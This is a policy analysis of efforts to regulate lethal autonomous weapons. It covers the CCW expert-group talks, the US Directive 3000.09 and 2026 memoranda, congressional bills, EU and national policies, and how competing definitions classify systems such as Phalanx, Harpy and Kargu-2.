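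Even if the group finishes the text, it can only recommend what legal form the text should take. A government that opposes binding rules could help draft the text for two years and then object when the parties consider making it a protocol. Supporters might have to choose between a strong, nonbinding text and a weaker one that their opponents would accept as law.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch criticized the lack of defined steps towards new rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu also regretted that procedural disagreements had stopped the conference from reviewing how states apply the existing convention.

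### Why the counts of supporters differ

Anews reported that after the conference, the ICRC urged governments to respond to a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. These states had supported a resolution in October in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. Nearly 100 states are also said to want binding limits, while Stop Killer Robots counted just over 70 that were ready to negotiate on the expert group's text.

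These numbers can all be right because they measure different commitments. Every UN member can vote in the First Committee, and "an instrument" includes non-binding texts, so a government that wants only a political declaration could vote in favor. Calling for binding limits is a bigger commitment, and agreeing to negotiate from a particular draft in a particular forum is bigger still. Most of the states in Stop Killer Robots' count are parties to the CCW.

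After the September session, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This number is a poor measure of support because it is the CCW's entire membership, including Russia, which wants no new restrictions, and any state that simply did not object.

### Leaving the CCW

If a state vetoes a treaty in 2028, its supporters could take the text drafted by the CCW's experts to the General Assembly for adoption, as governments did with the Arms Trade Treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty at a UN conference in March 2013. Its supporters moved it to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Russia, China and India abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020.

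Another option is a treaty that willing governments negotiate on their own. In October 1996 Canada invited states to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997, and they did. Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions in February 2007, and governments agreed on a treaty in May 2008. Meanwhile the CCW's parties worked on a weaker cluster munitions protocol. Because they decided by consensus, supporters of stricter rules could also block an agreement, and the protocol collapsed in 2011 because dozens of states thought it would undermine the ban.

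Both treaties were negotiated quickly because the states that disliked them stayed away. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel belong to neither. Campaigners argue that such treaties also stigmatize a weapon among governments that never join, which may discourage some from using it. This effect has limits, since the United States still supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

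At the September United Nations meeting, Singapore's delegate described a binding instrument as the "gold standard" for many states, but doubted that it would be effective if the countries best able to develop and operate autonomous weapons stayed out. South Africa's delegate wanted negotiations but warned against moving them outside the CCW, because separate processes could deepen the divisions between states. Belgium's delegate respected the preference for the CCW, but said at the March session that the convention exists to serve the world.

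A treaty without the major powers would still bind the armies and manufacturers of the states that joined, and those states could refuse to supply prohibited weapons to others. It would do much less to slow an arms race between the United States, Russia and China. Keeping the talks in the CCW until 2028 is therefore a reasonable choice, provided supporters are prepared to leave if the group produces nothing. A credible alternative forum might also make opponents more willing to compromise.

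### Political commitments

Governments can also make promises without a treaty. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The summits address military AI generally, so they can consider decision-support systems, which the Geneva definition leaves out.

The record of these documents as a substitute for law is discouraging. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from The Hague, but China did not endorse the Seoul document. In Spain, only about a third of the governments present endorsed the outcome, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

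The United States introduced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They pledge to review the legality of military AI systems, test them, train the people who use them, and include safeguards such as the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not prohibit any weapons, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

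Voluntary commitments are faster to adopt and easier to revise than a treaty. They can also help armies agree on testing methods that a later treaty could require. But a government can abandon them at any time, and too few of the main military powers have joined to settle fears that a rival will cheat.

### Computing in the negotiations

In the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch's summary of the agreed elements covers the weapons, their users, and measures meant to reduce risk, but not data centers, chips or cloud services. Under the American declaration, armed forces should develop and use AI responsibly, but it likewise places no limits on the computers they use.

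The Geneva talks probably came closest to restricting the use of AI computing for weapons development in a paragraph on manufacturing, which was later deleted. If states had agreed not to manufacture certain weapons, a drafter could have argued that training their software was part of making them. Armenia's delegate also wanted the text to address transfers of military technology with autonomous capabilities, which might have been a starting point for rules on suppliers, but the revised draft of September 3 did not include this.

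Some states would resist going further. Türkiye's delegate said for the record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and industrial activity, or require anyone to share source code or training data. An inspector checking whether a data center had been used to train AI for a prohibited weapon might need to see both the code and the data. India's delegate wanted any future framework to leave room for legitimate research and peaceful uses of the technology.

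The new mandate concerns an instrument on autonomous weapons, so a general ban on using AI computing to develop weapons would be well outside it. A narrower rule against developing prohibited autonomous weapons might fit, if the group returns to the question of manufacturing before the end of 2028. Until then, any restriction on the computing will have to come from national governments or the companies that provide it.

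## National laws and military policies

A government can restrict its own forces without an international agreement in Geneva. It can issue a military directive, pass a statute, attach conditions to a budget, or reject weapons that fail a legal review. These instruments differ mainly in who can change them and how easily.

### How a state binds its own forces

A directive is an order from a defense ministry to its own staff. In the United States, the defense secretary or the deputy secretary can issue, amend or cancel one without a vote, and the president can overrule both. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to its directive on autonomous weapons, but Congress would have to pass a law to reverse the change.

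A statute is harder to pass and harder to undo than a military policy. A U.S. bill needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In the Senate, it usually also needs 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Once the law is in force, the secretary of defense cannot waive its requirements unless the law allows it.

Legislatures can also withhold money. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the stopgap spending law that President Trump signed in September 2026 generally bars the Pentagon from starting new programs until Congress passes full-year funding. Although the law does not concern autonomy, it delays a new autonomous weapon as effectively as a rule written for that purpose. Such conditions expire automatically, in this case on December 11. Congress can also place conditions on officials, as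 in the Senate's latest defense bill, which restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*).

The European Union's regulation establishing the European Defence Fund for 2021 to 2027 bars the fund from financing the development of lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to select and strike people. The fund can still finance projects on early warning and defensive countermeasures. The rule covers only EU funding, so a member state can pay for an excluded weapon from its own budget.

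Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers reviewing a drone designed to attack tanks would want to know how often it strikes buses in tests and whether a commander could keep it away from civilians. They might approve it on condition that troops use it only far from towns.

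A ministry can reorganize its weapons reviews, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges the state to conduct them unless it leaves the protocol. Article 36 is a modest safeguard, however. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, so outsiders rarely learn whether a review was careful or took place at all. Reviewers also apply only existing law, so they cannot reject a weapon for lacking meaningful human control unless a rule requires such control. If the state joined a treaty with such a rule, reviewers would have to apply it, because Article 36 covers every rule of international law that binds the state.

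The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policies, which also determine how quickly reviews must be done. A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026, calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described the aim as reforming lengthy approval processes. Ten days may be plenty of time to review a radio jammer, but it is very little for lawyers to study the test results of software that selects its own targets.

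### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive does not ban any autonomous weapon, though some need approval from senior officials.

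The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks but not all tanks of a given model. A drone that circles over several square kilometers and dives on any tank is therefore autonomous, while one that can only pursue a column the operator has selected is semi-autonomous. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that make the seeker likely to find only the chosen targets, so the classification depends partly on how crews behave. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means and recommends updating the definitions.

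An autonomous weapon that requires senior review must pass it twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The third approval must come from the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

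At the first stage, the officials verify that the design allows for human judgment and that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or prompt for more input. They also check that engineers have a plan for testing it and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second stage, they verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, that trained operators can see its status and switch its functions on and off, and that the lawyers have completed their review.

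Formal development starts fairly late. In a major program it begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a particular design, and in other programs after a preliminary design review. Researchers can therefore build early prototypes and train recognition software before senior officials have to approve the weapon. The second approval is required before fielding, which means operational use, so tests, exercises and experiments do not need it.

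Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects such as missiles;
- operator-supervised systems that strike objects to defend remotely operated or autonomous vehicles and vessels; and
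- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal force without physical impact against objects.

These weapons must still allow for human judgment and undergo testing and legal review. None of the exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that targets people, so such a weapon always needs senior review. The officials may approve it, whereas the ICRC would prohibit it.

The directive does not cover some technology, including mines, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. A headquarters program that only proposes targets to staff officers would probably not count as a weapon.

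In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior reviewers may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver. But the waiver applies only to the approvals and the checks that go with them, so the weapon must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment.

American policy requires a new review of an approved weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. Lawyers must also review planned modifications. The Geneva experts dropped a similar requirement from their text in September, so American policy is stricter than their text on this point.

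It is hard to tell how often officials have used the procedure. Human Rights Watch (2023) quoted a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review in the 2012 version of the directive. A Pentagon official asked about this in January 2023 declined to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no program had needed the review, or the reviews were secret. Experts in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) regarded the revised directive as encouragement to build such weapons. That reading is fair because developers now have a flowchart showing how to get an autonomous weapon approved.

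### What the January 2026 memorandum changed

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The public text of the AI memorandum (Department of War, 2026) never mentions Directive 3000.09 or human judgment, and it does not cancel any policy on autonomous weapons. It therefore does not support Human Rights Watch's claim that the memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. That summer, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) and Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* treated the requirement as existing policy.

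The memorandum made the directive easier to bypass. It told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive is not a statute, so the board could in principle waive even the human-judgment rule, which the directive's own waiver provision leaves in place. The same under secretary is one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development, and so must both scrutinize new weapons and remove barriers to them. In an account published by Air University, Hegseth described a "barrier removal SWAT team" in the under secretary's office and included testing and evaluation among the possible barriers.

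Hegseth also ordered the chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's AI ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy. If officials rewrote those documents, they would change the requirements for these weapons without amending the directive.

Other instructions would be hard to reconcile with careful review. Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models deployed within 30 days of public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Replacing the model inside an autonomous weapon could change the weapon's behavior enough to require another senior review, and 30 days is probably too short for the realistic testing that the directive requires. The memorandum also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use",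 which conflicts with the limits that the AI company Anthropic placed on its products.

Human Rights Watch was right to worry about the direction of policy, but the public memorandum did not repeal the rule. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which could change that conclusion.

Hegseth's memorandum promises substantial investment in computing "from datacenters to the edge", meaning both large facilities and small processors in the field. One project, Ender's Foundry, expands AI simulation, and another, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A rule against using data centers to develop weapons would affect both projects. In June the president also directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

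### The bills in Congress

In 2026, several members of Congress proposed legal limits, some in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The table draws on *AI Guardrails Act*, a summary of Senator Slotkin's bill by her office, and on accounts by Axios and the Arms Control Association. A dash means the source mentions no such provision, though the bill may contain one.

| Proposal | Main ban or requirement | Who must approve or decide | Exemptions and waivers | Records | Nuclear weapons |
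|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement, and AI for domestic mass surveillance | People set the limits on lethal force | — | — | Bans AI for launch or detonation |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | — | — | — | — | Bans AI for nuclear targeting |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs) | Requires human oversight, approval or a "human-in-the-loop" for intentional lethal force | Commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years | Missile defense is exempt | — | — |
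| Senate committee's defense authorization text | Requires appropriate levels of human judgment, supervision and a way to intervene or stop | Senior officials, under the directive's existing review process | — | Target-selection data and logic, and a repository of incidents | Bans AI for any decision to launch or detonate |

Other proposals on autonomous weapons and military AI included Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act and a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Senate committee took substantial parts of its text from the Kelly-Subramanyam bill.

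The bipartisan House bill may prove less strict than it sounds, because it accepts "oversight" as an alternative to approval, and a supervisor watching a screen might satisfy that. Its rule on checking targets is more concrete and also covers decision-support systems. If software picked out a suspected missile launcher in satellite images, the commander would need another source, such as a scout's report, before striking. The requirement would end after five years, when commanders may rely on such software far more than they do now.

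Slotkin's ban also depends on what counts as human involvement. Her summary describes people setting the "left and right parameters" of lethal force. An officer who limits a drone to one valley for ten minutes has arguably set those parameters, even if nobody approves the individual strikes.

The Senate committee's text is the most detailed, but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, both Democrats, introduced most of the language on June 8, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the bill. The text would require operators to receive adequate monitoring data and be able to take manual control. It would also write the directive's review process into law, which matters more since January because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute.

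The committee would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argued that the proposals in Congress still left important gaps in protecting civilians. None of the provisions in the table limits the use of data centers or chips to develop weapons.

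### Nuclear launch

In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed a bipartisan bill to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons. The ban would require little change from the armed forces. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a person "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a statute would prevent a later president from abandoning the policy alone.

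A launch ban covers only the final step. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If a modern system used AI to produce such a warning, a president might have a few minutes to decide and little other information, yet the ban would not apply to that warning. Gillibrand's proposal goes further by keeping AI out of nuclear targeting. The Senate committee did not adopt it, and a ban on targeting would not cover early warning either.

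### Where the authorization bill stands

The Senate committee's text is part of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. According to Greenberg Traurig, the House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22. The Senate committee had approved its own 18 to 9, but on July 14 the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin considering it, short of the 60 votes required. Democrats objected to overall spending and to the conflict with Iran.

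Staff from the two chambers began working on a compromise in September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called a vote unlikely before December and reported that the senior Democrat on the House committee was unsure whether President Trump would sign the bill. Negotiators had not settled it by early December. One disputed provision, in the Senate text, would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced a similar Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Pentagon published milestones for it on December 3, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts from the head of the House committee.

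The rules on human judgment could easily drop out of the compromise. A system for reporting AI incidents is more likely to survive because the House bill also contains one, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

If Congress does not enact the NDAA by January 3, 2027, both versions expire. But Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, who helped write the Senate's framework, is in line to chair the Senate committee. He could put the same language into next year's bill, though President Trump could still veto it.

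### The European Union's military exemption

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on many developers and users of AI, but Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private companies as well as armies. According to the recital on the exemption, national security remains the responsibility of member states, and international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

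The exemption applies only to exclusively military use. A program that recognizes tanks for an army is exempt, but if the developer also sells it to the police for tracking vehicles, the program must comply with the Act for that use. A company that offers a general-purpose model to the public still has its duties under the Act when an army becomes a customer.

The Act already regulates some AI models according to the amount of computing used to train them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places extra duties on the model's developer. A drafter could measure computing the same way, but the threshold would not identify weapons work because it does not depend on what the computing is for. Training the recognition software for a small drone would also take far less computing than the threshold.

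### The United Kingdom, China and New Zealand

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement might mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The ministry does not rule out AI in weapons, and it can revise the policy without Parliament's approval. However, the United Kingdom must review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, to which it is a party.

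China proposed a very narrow ban in its 2022 working paper for the Geneva experts. The paper described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all these traits to be banned, a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch, which most armies would want anyway. The paper sets out a negotiating position and does not show what orders the Chinese armed forces have received. China is also a party to the protocol.

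In 2023 the Harviard Human Rights Clinic listed both countries as having resisted negotiating a binding treaty. New Zealand supports a treaty, and in 2021 its Cabinet decided to seek to ban autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal and ethical requirements, and to regulate the rest. The policy also considers the interests of the country's armed forces and technology industry.

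That decision mainly guides New Zealand's diplomacy, and a later Cabinet could change it. The country has bound itself more firmly on nuclear weapons. A 1987 act makes it a crime to manufacture, acquire or possess a nuclear explosive device there, and only Parliament can repeal it.

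## Deciding which weapons are prohibited

The Geneva expert group, the Pentagon and the ICRC define autonomous weapons in similar words, but the definitions differ enough that some weapons count as autonomous under one and not another. A drafter has to define the whole category first and then choose which weapons within it to ban.

### Three definitions

- The December 18, 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS covers a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks.
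- The American Directive 3000.09 covers a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- The ICRC's definition covers weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets without human intervention.

The expert group changed its text twice in 2026. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that the June draft excluded any weapon whose users have determined the specific target or group of targets. The September version kept this exclusion. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) describes the September version as covering one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target with force. The June draft used the same three verbs.

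The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The same is true of the other two definitions, so even a radar-guided gun from 1980 can be an autonomous weapon.

### Which functions the weapon must perform

Every verb joined by "and" adds a condition that a weapon must meet, so a definition with three verbs can cover fewer weapons than one with two. In May 2025 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed "identify" and left "select and engage" because he thought selecting a target included identifying it. Many delegations agreed that this left fewer loopholes. Others considered identification a separate stage and worried that the shorter phrase would make it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from ordinary ones. The December text restored "identify".

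Nobody has settled what "identify" means. Sari, a professor of international law, found five meanings in the group's debates. At one extreme, it means detecting an object with a sensor, which any homing missile does. At the other, it means judging that the object is a lawful military target. If a court adopted the second meaning, the definition would cover almost nothing, because current weapons do not make that judgment. The most common meaning, which lies in between, is that the weapon matches an object against a target profile.

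Even under that meaning, a manufacturer could argue that a person identified the target by loading the profile before launch. The December text closes this loophole by counting a weapon as autonomous even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets.

Replacing "and" with "or" would greatly widen the definition. In 2019 the group referred to autonomy in the identification, selection or engagement of a target, which would cover software that only identifies targets. A draft from August 2024 also included systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", which could have covered decision-support systems. The next draft, in November, omitted those words.

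The reference to a combination of weapons and technology matters because several machines can carry out an attack together. One drone might find a tank and send its position to a second drone, which attacks. A definition applied to each drone separately could exclude both, since the first carries no explosive and the second does not search. Delegates argued until the last week about how to express this. According to a United Nations transcript, one suggested the plain phrase "operating together" instead of "functionally integrated".

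### Lethal weapons or all weapons

The word "lethal" is in the expert group's mandate, but not in the American or ICRC definition. A strict reading could exclude a drone that destroys unattended radars, or one meant to injure people without killing them. The December text prevents this by including weapons that can be used only to cause injury or damage objects.

In September 2026, South Korea's delegate proposed that the main definition refer to lethal force or causing death, according to the United Nations transcript. Panama's delegate objected that humanitarian law also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. New Zealand's delegate feared that the addition would narrow the definition or contradict the clause on non-lethal uses.

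Stop Killer Robots wants any treaty to omit the word "lethal" because lethality is an effect of a weapon's use, not a characteristic of the weapon. Omitting it is the better choice for a drafter, since the same explosive may kill a truck's driver or destroy an empty truck, and the engineers who build the weapon cannot know which it will do.

### Capability, use and activation

The September definition depends on capability, and so does the American one, which refers to what a weapon "can" do. The ICRC's wording has no "can", so one could read it as covering a drone only when the drone actually selects its own targets.

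An inspector can check a weapon's capability by examining and testing it. Establishing how an army used the weapon requires mission records or battlefield evidence, which the army may control. A capability test also covers weapons that soldiers always operate by hand, but this does little harm if the rules require only human control, since those soldiers already exercise it. Software updates are a greater problem because they can quickly add the capability, so an inspection is valid only for the version inspected.

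Under all three definitions, activating a weapon does not count as intervening. Otherwise no weapon would qualify, because somebody always activates it. Choosing the target does count, but it is often unclear whether a person has done so.

According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category, and the weapon selects which of its members to strike, the weapon is autonomous. Bangladesh's delegate wanted to exclude only weapons aimed at a "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each target in the group.

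Ireland's delegate warned that the exclusion ignored time and distance. An officer might choose a column of eight army trucks, but when the weapon arrived 40 minutes later, the column might have split and a bus might have joined one part. Because the officer chose the group, a manufacturer could claim that the weapon was not autonomous. Brazil's delegate proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack. In den Bosch's recorded explanation includes no such limit, so a drafter should add one.

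Lawyers also disagree about how much of the legal judgment a user can make when activating a weapon. The ICRC places all of it at that point, but Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object attacked, so nobody can complete it before the weapon has found that target. If he is right, some verification happens after launch, and the law must either allow the machine to do part of it or require a person to remain involved.

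### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

A two-tier treaty prohibits some autonomous weapons and sets conditions for using the others. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such a protocol before the November conference, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*. The conference did not adopt their proposal, but the conference president expects the next two years of talks to clarify which weapons can be prohibited and which can only be regulated, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

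In the December 2025 text, for example, the first tier prohibited using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. States were also not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer these weapons, except for the minimum needed for training and for developing countermeasures. The second tier recommended limits on target types, area, duration and number of strikes, as well as a way to deactivate the weapon. It also recommended that states prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission, including through real-time machine learning, without human involvement.

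This first tier adds little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that cannot be used lawfully. It also gives manufacturers an easy defense, because nearly any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere, even if only against warships far from civilians.

The ICRC (2026) proposes two bans, one on unpredictable weapons and one on weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". These bans are more useful than a general reference to the law because they describe features that a manufacturer or commander can recognize.

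### Unpredictable weapons

Most of the states that called for a treaty at the 2025 consultations in New York wanted to ban unpredictable weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). But such a ban could mean either of two rules.

A rule against unpredictable weapons could ban any type of weapon that nobody can predict well enough anywhere, perhaps because its software keeps learning, or it could depend on the circumstances of each attack. The December text took the second approach and prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in those circumstances. Under that rule, a commander could release a tank-hunting drone over an empty desert but not over a town.

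The second rule is easier to justify because a weapon's behavior depends as much on its surroundings as on its software. But it gives arms manufacturers little guidance. The first rule would guide them better if the treaty banned a specific feature, such as the ability to change the target profile after activation. Otherwise, the treaty would need to set a required level of predictability and a way to measure it.

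The final September report contains neither rule. States also removed its references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Without those references, the report is a weak basis for restricting AI computing, which people use mainly before a weapon exists.

### Weapons that target people

A ban on targeting people would cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person, for example by body heat, gait or a face, so inspectors would not need to measure the weapon's predictability. The ban would still allow a weapon that attacks tanks, even though it kills the crews, because the ICRC's proposal concerns targeting humans "directly".

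That word will cause disputes. A profile might consist of the signal from a handheld radio or the shape of a motorcycle. Both are objects, but attacking one nearly always means attacking the person carrying or riding it. A drafter could close this loophole by also prohibiting profiles that use an object to locate individual people. The rule would need an exception for vehicles such as tanks, which armies attack because the vehicles themselves have military value.

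When enforcing limits on computing, inspectors could not tell that a weapon falls under the ban just by finding images of people in its training data. A responsible manufacturer of tank-hunting drones needs those images too, so that the drone can recognize civilians and hold its fire. Inspectors would have to find out what the software does after it recognizes a person.

### Five systems and the evidence of their use

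The best-known missile-defense gun, the American Phalanx, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Its radar searches for incoming threats, and the system can evaluate, track and fire at them without an operator's input. In January 2024 the American destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile fired from Yemen.

In 1991, the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an enemy missile, and the Phalanx on a nearby frigate fired at the cloud and hit the *Missouri*. The frigate's crew had not chosen that target, which suggests that the Phalanx selected it. Britain nevertheless argued in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets but does not select them by its own reasoning. Requiring "reasoning" would exclude most existing autonomous weapons and leave officials arguing about what counts as reasoning.

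The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It detects radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without human approval. An ordinary anti-radar missile can home in on the same signals, but its crew normally fires it at a radar they have already selected. There is little public evidence of how armies have used the Harpy in combat. Azerbaijan used its successor, the Harop, against Armenian forces in 2020, but the Harop has a camera that lets an operator choose the target.

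Drones that complete an attack after losing radio contact are common in Ukraine. Both sides jam radio signals, so manufacturers have added software that keeps following a target the pilot has marked on a screen. The software typically takes over for the last few hundred meters, where hills and jamming often break the connection. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which jamming does not affect, so autonomy is not the only solution to jamming.

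It is well established that drones in Ukraine finish attacks on targets chosen by people, but it is plausible and unproven that some choose their own. In 2023 the Ukrainian developers of the Saker Scout drone claimed that it had carried out some attacks without an operator. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Neither claim came from an independent source. By September 2026, InfoCom had cited reports that Russia and Ukraine were both testing fleets of autonomous drones. But Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. For example, a powerful processor found in a drone's wreckage does not show whether a pilot marked the target before the connection failed.

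The same difficulty affects the most famous case, the Turkish Kargu-2. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on its use against retreating forces in Libya the year before. The panel described weapons programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". It did not state that the Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating autonomously, or explain how it knew which mode the operators used, though many news outlets treated this as the first autonomous killing. The manufacturer, STM, said an operator had to choose the target.

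Sari adds that even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the drone carried out the whole military targeting process. That standard is much stricter than any of the three definitions, which require only that the weapon find and strike a target matching its profile. One advantage of a capability test is that an inspector with a working Kargu-2 could determine whether it met the expert group's definition without knowing what happened in Libya.

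South Korean companies have built sentry guns that detect people with cameras and heat sensors. Samsung built the SGR-A1 for the border with North Korea, and South Korean officials have said that a person decides whether it fires. DoDAAM said the first version of its Super aEgis II could fire automatically, but that customers asked for safeguards. Neither gun is confirmed to have killed anyone without an operator's approval. Under a capability test, either gun would still count as autonomous if a hidden setting allowed it to fire by itself.

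Software that proposes targets includes the American Maven Smart System, which combines information from many sensors for military staff, and Israel's Lavender, which reportedly marked people as suspected fighters.

### How the definitions classify them

The table assumes that the ship's gun and the sentry gun are in automatic mode. The expert group's column refers to the group's September definition.

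| System | Expert group | US policy | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile-defense gun | Autonomous | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review if supervised on a crewed ship | Autonomous; allowed with limits |
| Loitering munition that searches for hostile radars | Autonomous | Autonomous; needs senior review | Autonomous; allowed with limits |
| Drone that loses contact and continues to the operator's target | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
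| The same drone, if it looks for a new target | Autonomous | Autonomous; needs senior review | Autonomous; must disable itself if nobody can intervene |
| Sentry gun that targets people | Autonomous, but not specifically banned | Autonomous; needs senior review | Prohibited |
| Software that proposes targets | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

All three definitions put the missile-defense gun in the same category as the sentry gun. A treaty that banned the whole category would remove a ship's protection against missiles, which is why most supporters of a treaty want two tiers.

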